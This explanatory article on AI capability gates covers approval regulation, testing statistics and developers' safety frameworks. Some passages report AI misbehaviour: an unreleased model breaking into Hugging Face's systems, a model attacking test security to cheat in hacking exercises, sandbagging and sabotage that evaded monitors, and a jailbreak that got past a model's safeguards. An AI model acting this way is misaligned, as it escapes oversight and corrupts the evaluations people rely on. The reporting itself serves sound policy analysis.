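# Should AI Releases Depend on Proven Safety Milestones?

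## What a capability gate is

A capability gate is a rule that an AI system may not move to a wider or riskier use until its developer has produced specified evidence and someone has accepted it. That use might be public release, or permission for the system to do something on its own that used to need a person's approval. Most of the argument over such gates concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, answer questions in biology and operate other programs, and its developer can release it to millions of people in a day.

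Some form of capability gate already exists. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, a policy that ties certain dangerous abilities to safeguards and release decisions, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Since June 2026 the US government has also had a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release, though Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. People disagree about whether a release should have to wait for evidence and, if so, who should decide whether the evidence is good enough.

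### The six parts of a gate

A full description of a gate must include what it covers, what triggers it, what evidence it requires, who judges that evidence, what happens if nobody decides in time, and how permission can end. For example, suppose a vendor sells an AI assistant that reads a company's invoices and prepares the payments. A clerk at the company checks each payment before any money moves. The vendor now wants the assistant to send payments by itself.

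The gate covers the step from preparing payments to sending them, and only for this version of the assistant. For invoices, the rule can simply be that the old permission doesn't carry over if the vendor swaps in a new underlying model. The question is harder for frontier models, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) explains in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, because cheap methods let people adapt one large model into many variants. A regulator who counts every variant as a new product will soon have too many to inspect well, but counting too few will let dangerous ones escape inspection.

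The next part is the trigger, the event that brings the gate into force. Here it is the vendor's request to drop the clerk's check, but a rule for frontier models needs a more general trigger. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush record of a US Senate hearing that May, records Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggesting two. One is the amount of computing power that goes into a model, which is easy to measure. The other, which Altman preferred, is a list of things a model can do, such as helping to create a new biological agent. This is harder to define, but Altman thought it was more accurate.

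As evidence, the gate requires 300 separate attempts to trick the assistant into paying a fraudster, using forged invoices, altered bank details and instructions hidden in attachments, and none may succeed. The vendor must write down the number of attempts and the pass mark before testing starts, so that it can't stop whenever the results happen to look good. More flexible methods can also prevent this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes one that controls the probability of stopping too early. Testers keep a running upper bound on the chance of meeting a failure they have not yet seen, and stop once it drops below a limit they chose beforehand.

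The judge is an auditor whom the customer hires and the vendor does not pay. The auditor has 30 days to answer, and if no answer comes by then, the clerk keeps checking payments. If silence counted as approval instead, a product could pass without review because the auditor was overworked. The drawback of the chosen default is that an overworked auditor can delay a product that may be sound.

Finally, one confirmed payment to a fraudster ends the permission. The clerk resumes the work within a day, and the vendor has to fix the fault and repeat the test. Withdrawing permission is simple for a feature the vendor can switch off remotely, but much harder for a product already in wide use. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that licenses medicines, is significantly less able to act once a drug is on the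 market. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, this part of the gate has almost no effect, because the developer can stop offering the file but can't recall copies people already have.

### Thresholds and milestones

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a system can do something dangerous and stronger safeguards are required. The payment assistant crosses one when it can work the bank's software from login to transfer without help. A safety milestone is a result that must be shown before the gate opens, to establish to a stated standard that the danger is contained. Here, that result is the 300 failed fraud attempts.

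Developers use the same pair under other names, and the Frontier Model Forum confusingly calls both thresholds. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where someone is trying to build a biological weapon. Once a model crosses that threshold, developers use an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Amazon, for instance, asks whether they prevent malicious users from reliably eliciting the dangerous ability.

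This is why a high score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can be bad news at a gate. Suppose a new version of the assistant completes 98% of banking tasks where the old one completed 70%. A fraudster who gets a forged invoice past the new version will now nearly always receive the money, and the score doesn't measure how often forgeries get past it. The new version may also be better at spotting forgeries, but only the fraud test can show whether it is. Similarly, in 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to a select group of technology companies. MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models* reports that the company did this because the model could find software flaws and potentially exploit them.

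A developer can honestly get a system through a gate by showing either that it is too weak to do the dangerous thing or that the safeguards hold. The first option stops being available as models improve.

### False passes and false stops

A gate can fail by letting a harmful product through (a false pass) or by holding back a safe one (a false stop). Suppose an auditor tests two payment assistants. The safe one is fooled by one fraud attempt in 500, a rate the customer accepts. The unsafe one is fooled by one in 50. The auditor doesn't know which is which and has only the results of 300 attempts to judge by.

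If the auditor allows up to two successful frauds, the careless assistant has about a 6% chance of passing and the sound one has about a 2% chance of failing. If the auditor allows none, the careless assistant's chance of passing drops to about 0.2%, but the sound assistant's chance of failing rises to 45%. Tightening the pass mark reduces false passes but increases false stops. To reduce both, the auditor needs more information. With 1,500 attempts and up to ten successful frauds allowed, the chance of each error falls below one in a thousand.

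Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, turns this into a rule. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts or half as often. Kaur calculates that the tester needs 915 prompts without a single harmful answer to bring the odds of the higher rate down to 1 to 100. If the higher rate is once in 10,000 prompts, the tester needs 92,097.

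Carter and Woolson (2004) argue in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* that small early trials can tolerate more mistaken passes than late ones, because a mistaken pass early on leads only to another trial, while a late one can expose large numbers of patients to a treatment that doesn't work. The same reasoning would favour lenient gates early and strict ones late for AI, provided the early group of users is small and the developer can withdraw the system.

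### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant passes, with no successful fraud in 300 attempts. Its failure rate could still be above zero, and a little algebra shows how high it could plausibly be.

Let *p* be the chance that any single attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a clean result would be very unlikely. The value to look for is the one at which a clean result has just a 5% chance of happening:

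(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore *np* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials show no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, that limit is 1%, so a customer who receives 200 forged invoices a year might still pay two of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

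Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature back to 1975. The statisticians Carter and Woolson use the same equation but let the researcher pick a confidence level other than 95%. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that at one dose may permanently damage the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researcher can say with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is under 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against reading such a result as proof that a treatment is harmless.

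Kaur applies the rule to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If a model gives no harmful answers to a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still give no harmful answers on the test 59% of the time. The assumption of independence often fails because test writers tend to produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts to a template and a modest correlation among the answers, Kaur estimates that the test provides only about 29% of the information its size suggests. For the payment assistant, the same reduction would make 300 fraud attempts equivalent to fewer than 90, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to over 3%.

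### Three borrowed models

People who propose gates for AI usually borrow from an older field, most often medicine. A drug company tests a new medicine on people in phases, and a regulator then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Carpenter calls this approval regulation and stresses that it requires both experiments and a government veto that depends on them, so a fee or form alone would not count.

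NASA developed technology readiness levels. Engineers use them to rate a technology from 1, where someone has observed the basic principle, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real operation.

The last model is the driving permit. In California, a company needs one permit to test a self-driving car with a person at the wheel, another to test it without one, and a third to open it to the public. This model is the closest of the three to the payment assistant, because each new permit gives the machine more freedom to act.

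### How the drug comparison entered the AI debate

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell later called for algorithms to go through trials like those for drugs, a passage the AI Now Institute included among its examples of how the idea spread. The idea reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when Altman, New York University professor emeritus Gary Marcus and IBM chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.

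Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. In Hendrix's transcript, Marcus begins with "a safety review like we used with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". Kennedy called it a good one and added, "I'm not sure I agree with it". Marcus also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them. He later told Senator Mazie Hirono that a developer should have to make a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms. Altman asked for an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke the licences, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. He told Hirono that the licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, not the models of that time. Montgomery didn't want a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

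The Associated Press' *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023) reports that Altman cited the United Nations' nuclear agency as the precedent, while Marcus cited the FDA. Critics soon said Altman wanted an FDA for AI anyway, and the label stuck. Within months, Markus Anderljung and colleagues had suggested requiring a government licence to deploy frontier models widely, and possibly to develop them, while Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called the whole approach a recipe for stagnation. The AI Now Institute, which took no side on whether to create an agency, judged "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thought the approach suited finished applications far better than the general models underneath them, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might cause.

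Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, revived the comparison in May 2026. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported him saying that new models should be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, the technology industry and others in the White House objected, and the order that followed in June made the reviews voluntary.

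### Four positions

The debate has settled into four positions. Some people want the government to approve a frontier model before its release, and *Certified Safe* (2024) asks policymakers to seriously consider this. Others would let developers set the thresholds and make the release decisions under their own published safety frameworks, with outsiders checking the work. A third group, including Thierer and Chilson, opposes any approval before release, expects it to slow innovation, and would rather deal with harms through other laws. A fourth group would put the gates earlier, on training and on the developer's own use of the model, because some of the dangers begin before release.

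## The case for government approval before release

Supporters of approval regulation want a government body to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release, with the legal power to refuse. Within months of the May 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Blumenthal's office published a framework, written with Senator Josh Hawley, under which an independent oversight body would license AI companies. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The framework covered "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and gave GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier, so a rule fixed at that level would cover many ordinary models.

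### Why supporters won't leave it to the developer

A developer earns the revenue from a release, but if someone uses the model for a cyberattack or to make a bioweapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought it. A developer deciding alone therefore has reason to accept more risk than those people would. The AI Now Institute describes a similar gap in everyday products between the "users" of an AI system, meaning the organisations that buy it, and its "subjects", the people on whom those organisations use it. For example, a job applicant rejected by a screening program had no say in the employer's decision to buy it.

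Competition makes this worse. A developer might want to spend another three months on testing but not do it, because a rival could take its customers in the meantime. A rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage, at least within one country. Voluntary testing doesn't, because a lab can quit at any time, as Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, thinks Congress has already made the mistake of letting technology companies regulate themselves. "We failed on social media (and still are)," he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

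Many organisations share the distrust but do not necessarily want licensing. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and others asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. The government could impose all of these requirements without making developers get permission to release a model.

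Supporters also worry about releases that nobody can reverse, such as the release of an open-weight model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that some of the danger comes before release, because a thief who copies an unreleased AI model has a working product. By comparison, there is little risk that anyone will seize and use a drug that fails its trials.

### How a veto produces evidence

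Supporters' other main argument is that a veto makes companies produce evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist. Carpenter and Ezell expect the regulator's standards to affect how much companies test, because the decision rests on tests that the companies must run. The regulator will probably want to be surer of a product than the company does, so the company has to test more than it would have chosen to.

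Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe product passes every trial, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each one, so each pass doubles the odds that the product is safe. A firm that is content to be 80% sure can stop after two passes, when the odds are 4 to 1. A regulator that wants to be 95% sure needs odds of at least 19 to 1, which takes five passes. The regulator's stricter standard cuts an unsafe product's chance of getting through from 25% to about 3%.

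A duty to publish results wouldn't have the same effect, because the firm could run its two trials, publish them and go ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for something closer to a duty to publish. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that he urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release.

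Even a rich drug company has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next medicine, because new medicines make more money than older ones, partly due to patents. Fines are a weaker incentive. The AI Now Institute says that large technology firms treat them as a line in the annual budget, whereas a drug company cannot sell a new medicine without approval. Frontier developers also depend heavily on their latest models, so a veto would probably influence them too.

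The AI Now Institute suggests that approval may matter as much for the knowledge it produces as for safety. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to its study, has written that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute also wants regulators to check whether AI products work, because without evidence of the benefits nobody can judge whether they outweigh the harms.

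Its study of the FDA also contains warnings. Drug companies' fees help pay for the agency's reviews, and the FDA has to submit its budgets to those companies, which risks giving them leverage over it. The agency also has help that an AI regulator would lack, because doctors can refuse to recommend a drug they think is useless and insurers can refuse to pay for it.

### What approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make government approval work for medicines, but they don't assume it would work for AI. The regulator can identify the product, a molecule, and the company responsible for it. It knows most of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and has established ways of measuring how often they occur. It can see that trials are taking place, because every drug under study in the United States must have a registered status with the FDA. Companies would struggle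 to sell a new drug in secret, partly because insurers pay for products on recognised lists. There are also few enough companies to keep track of, and doctors and other health professionals enforce their own standards.

Frontier AI fits these conditions less well. People can turn one model into many variants, which makes the product hard to define. This makes it difficult both to decide which variants need a licence and to collect evidence that applies to all of them. A regulator can pool the outcomes of thousands of patients who take the same drug, but if a thousand companies each retrain a model slightly or connect it to different software, the regulator may learn little about the other versions from an accident with one.

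Testing is harder still. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't put probabilities on them. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be even more uncertain, because some of the harms may be ones nobody has thought of. Testers tend to look for failures that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

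This limits what a veto can achieve. In the example above, five trials were enough because each one caught half of the unsafe products. If the trials instead tested for the wrong things, so that an unsafe product passed each one 95% of the time, the regulator would need 58 passes in a row to be 95% sure the product was safe. A regulator can force a company to run more trials, but if nobody knows what to test for, the extra trials mostly add cost.

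The third weakness in the comparison with drug approval is that harm from AI may spread. A dangerous drug mainly injures the people who take it, but Carpenter and Ezell describe the risk from general-purpose models as potentially "contagious". A country could refuse a model and still be harmed by its release elsewhere, and strict rules might push developers towards countries with looser ones. They therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging, because Europe long required weaker evidence than the United States did but later moved towards the stricter American approach.

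Checking that companies do what they promise is also a problem. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell found no similar degree of oversight for frontier AI developers. Even the FDA has trouble once a drug is on sale. Companies made 85 commitments to further study the new drugs it approved in 2008, and five years after approval they had fulfilled only 26.

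They conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier AI may not exist yet, and that the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they say this doesn't prove that such regulation is impossible, and they take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate even medicines. American drug law developed slowly. The government gained the power to remove products from the market in 1906, began reviewing them before sale in the 1930s, and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. AI regulation could likewise begin with registration and incident reports, and become stricter as tests improve.

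Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this gradual route has a problem, because the worst harms might be hard to recover from. Supporters of early approval can fairly argue that learning from accidents is a poor plan if one of the first accidents could be a catastrophe. That is a good reason to start building a regulator now, but it doesn't improve the tests, and a regulator that starts early will have to base its first decisions on weak ones.

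### Two gates for the largest projects

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for only the largest AI projects. It cites the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as agencies that have used approval successfully.

The scheme has two main checkpoints. At the first, a developer must get the regulator's approval to begin a large-scale training run. Because there is no model to test yet, the regulator must judge the project by other evidence, such as the developer's plans and security. If the regulator approves, the developer trains the model under continuing scrutiny.

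The second gate comes before deployment. Experiments on the model must now show that it is safe, and the developer can't legally put it on the market until the regulator approves. Monitoring continues after approval. If the regulator refuses, the model still exists and someone could steal it, which only the first gate can prevent.

The author expects five difficulties. One is that a developer might deploy a model without permission. Carpenter and Ezell are somewhat hopeful about this one, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may be able to notice the training. Another difficulty is specifying what makes a model ready for deployment. The buyer of a payment assistant can settle on 300 failed fraud attempts as the standard, but a general-purpose model does thousands of different jobs, and no single test covers them all. The regulator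 also needs reliable experiments, and experiments can miss harms that nobody has thought to test for.

The other two difficulties concern workload. The regulator has to filter out safe models before they enter the process and keep the burden of regulation low. Both would reduce false stops and delays, but if the filter wrongly classes a dangerous model as safe, nobody will run the experiments that might have exposed the danger.

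### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

By August 2026, when Sexton wrote a memo for Third Way, the US government was already intervening in AI releases, and much of the memo criticizes how it did so. In June, an export control directive had in effect suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told officials who weren't involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but was treated very differently, which made the decision look political whether or not it was.

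Sexton wants a fixed procedure instead. Any lab that planned to release a frontier model in the United States would have to submit it for an independent review, and a model that failed could not go on the market. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Reviewers would consult the intelligence agencies, publish as much of their reasoning as practical, and keep evaluating the model after release. Any decision to block or release a model would be temporary and, where possible, reversible.

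Sexton says the goal isn't to give the government "a standing veto", because it already has one. But a rule that keeps a failed model off the market is a veto in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. Under such a rule, the government would have to review every frontier model and then decide whether to veto it, rather than simply acting when someone raised an alarm.

The memo leaves open who should review the models. One candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. It could obtain classified information more easily than a private company. But government agencies can take years to make decisions, while developers release new models every few months, and a president could misuse CAISI's authority. The government could instead license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. They might be faster and harder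 for the White House to influence, but the labs would pay them, so they could end up approving models without properly scrutinising them.

Either arrangement needs a stronger CAISI. Its budget is $15 million, and Sexton calls for at least $100 million a year. But more money won't solve everything quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that proposed federal rules rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet and will take years to develop. If Congress overrode state AI laws before those methods and assessors were ready, the public could be left for a time with neither state nor federal protection.

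### The MONITOR Act

Senator Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 as part of what his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls a "major AI safety package". According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, the bill would create a full licensing regime in which developers of advanced AI models would need approval before releasing them. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, independent verification organisations would carry them out, and the government could block a model it considered dangerous. The number of developers that would have to apply depends on which models count as advanced. The basic sanction would be that a company can't release its product without approval, which the AI Now Institute considers very effective in medicine.

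Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI, for example, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration later permitted a broad launch, which the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, regards as government approval in practice. Under a statute, developers would know in advance that they needed permission, although the law would probably face a free-speech challenge in court.

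The FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Sexton objected that nobody would have to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it. Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require that decision before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

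In September Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Under the MONITOR Act, the government would rely on outside organisations for its evidence. Developers who could choose or pay those organisations would have some influence over the tests that decided whether they got a licence.

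## The case for developers' own thresholds with outside checks

Most leading developers already decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Each publishes a safety framework, so outsiders can compare what the company does with what it promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a framework. Supporters of this arrangement would strengthen the outside checks but leave the release decision with the developer.

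### Why the developer might be the better judge

Dangerous abilities are hard for outsiders to measure. An attacker will try to get past a model's refusals, so testers need a version that hardly ever refuses, running at its most powerful settings with the best supporting software. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for such tests, but outsiders can run them only if OpenAI supplies that version. OpenAI's staff can also test a model during training, before a regulator would have a finished product to review.

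Tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test material might have leaked into Astra's training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If Congress had written the old test into a statute, replacing it could have taken years. This is a good argument against putting tests in statutes, but a weaker one against requiring approval, because a law can let an agency choose the tests.

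A developer can know its model better than anyone else and still misjudge what it can do. During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A regulator relying on OpenAI's forecasts might well have made the same mistake, but the episode is still a reason not to treat a developer's confidence as evidence.

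Supporters reply that published commitments let others audit a developer's judgment. If a company promises to hold a model back until certain safeguards are in place, employees, journalists and regulators can check whether it did. But the promise has to be precise enough for them to tell when the company breaks it.

### From threshold to release decision

OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. It tracks only abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. It reaches Critical when it creates a kind of danger with no real precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

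In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can work without a person's help to develop zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, against many well-protected systems that society depends on. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

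OpenAI starts with automated tests. Staff decide beforehand what score on each test would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can ask for deeper testing by experts. The committee then makes its judgment based on all the evidence, not just the scores.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The committee can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. In the payment assistant example, the vendor's own managers would decide whether the assistant had passed the fraud test.

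Anthropic relies less on tests chosen in advance. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. One of its thresholds is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it sets out the evidence and argues that the remaining risks are justified. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the argument is good enough.

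Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It looks for early warning signs that a model is approaching one and prepares safeguards to apply when the model reaches it. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* also provides for a risk assessment for the first external release of each new frontier model.

### What happened when Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

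OpenAI paused Astra work that failed to meet stricter security rules and continued work that met them. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

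Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. The company let some of the work continue before it had decided that Astra was Critical, and the new safeguards were in place by the time it decided. But someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected more of the work to stop.

The evidence for release was real but incomplete. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts are independent and each has the remaining 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the attacker has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once in eight attempts. That isn't the chance of a successful cyberattack, because OpenAI has other defences, including automated classifiers that look for abuse.

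OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a big improvement, but by the rule of three, even 100 tests without an attempt could not rule out a true rate of almost 3%.

Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules in other tests.

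That may have been a reasonable decision, but nobody outside OpenAI could have said in July what Astra would have to do to pass. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet on 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra, the update was still only a plan. The gate delayed a model and cost the company money, but OpenAI worked out much of what passing meant when it already had the model.

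Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### What the companies have changed

Anthropic has made the largest change. In September 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptably low, and it repeated that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, it no longer committed to keeping the promise regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to doing the latter alone.

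Anthropic says that if a model could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, developers should make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even by stealing the model. It thinks this would probably require security close to SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. By contrast, its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them.

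Anthropic's reason is that one careful company can't keep the overall risk low. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It admits this situation hasn't arisen yet. It still promises to delay a model powerful enough to automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but a company in a close race would rarely have such evidence.

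Some of the 2026 changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports, set public safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the extra transparency but points out that it still relies largely on self-reporting. GovAI would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company won't keep, but it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

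OpenAI last fully revised its framework on 15 April 2025, when it released version 2. It made AI self-improvement a separate category with its own thresholds. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules instead.

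Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI therefore can't drop to the level of its least careful rival, but that rival still influences how far it can go.

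The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found version 2 clearer than version 1 and much better on the dangers of misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The Astra release, more than a year later, supports that criticism.

OpenAI now plans to rewrite its framework again, saying it needs a broader approach that covers training as well as release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company explained that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Axios saw the slowdown as a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company. Anthropic says its commitment to scaling AI safely hasn't changed.

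Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it described its thresholds for misaligned models as exploratory and didn't say how much risk it would accept from such models. Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, tightened security against misuse by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced groups. It also added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, alongside the critical ones (Google DeepMind, 2025; post later updated). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the update an improvement overall but describes the new section on governance as thin. Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

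### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed how much twelve frameworks commit companies to do. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for the decisions. The researchers scored each company on every criterion, quoted its framework and gave reasons for the scores, then combined the scores using weights.

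Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Copying would help more in some areas than in others. The best practices added up to 75% on governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, where the median was 20%. They added up to only 39% on analysing risk. One explanation the researchers offer is that AI companies can borrow governance from older industries but may still have to develop ways of measuring AI risk.

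Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, which leaves outsiders little to hold them to.

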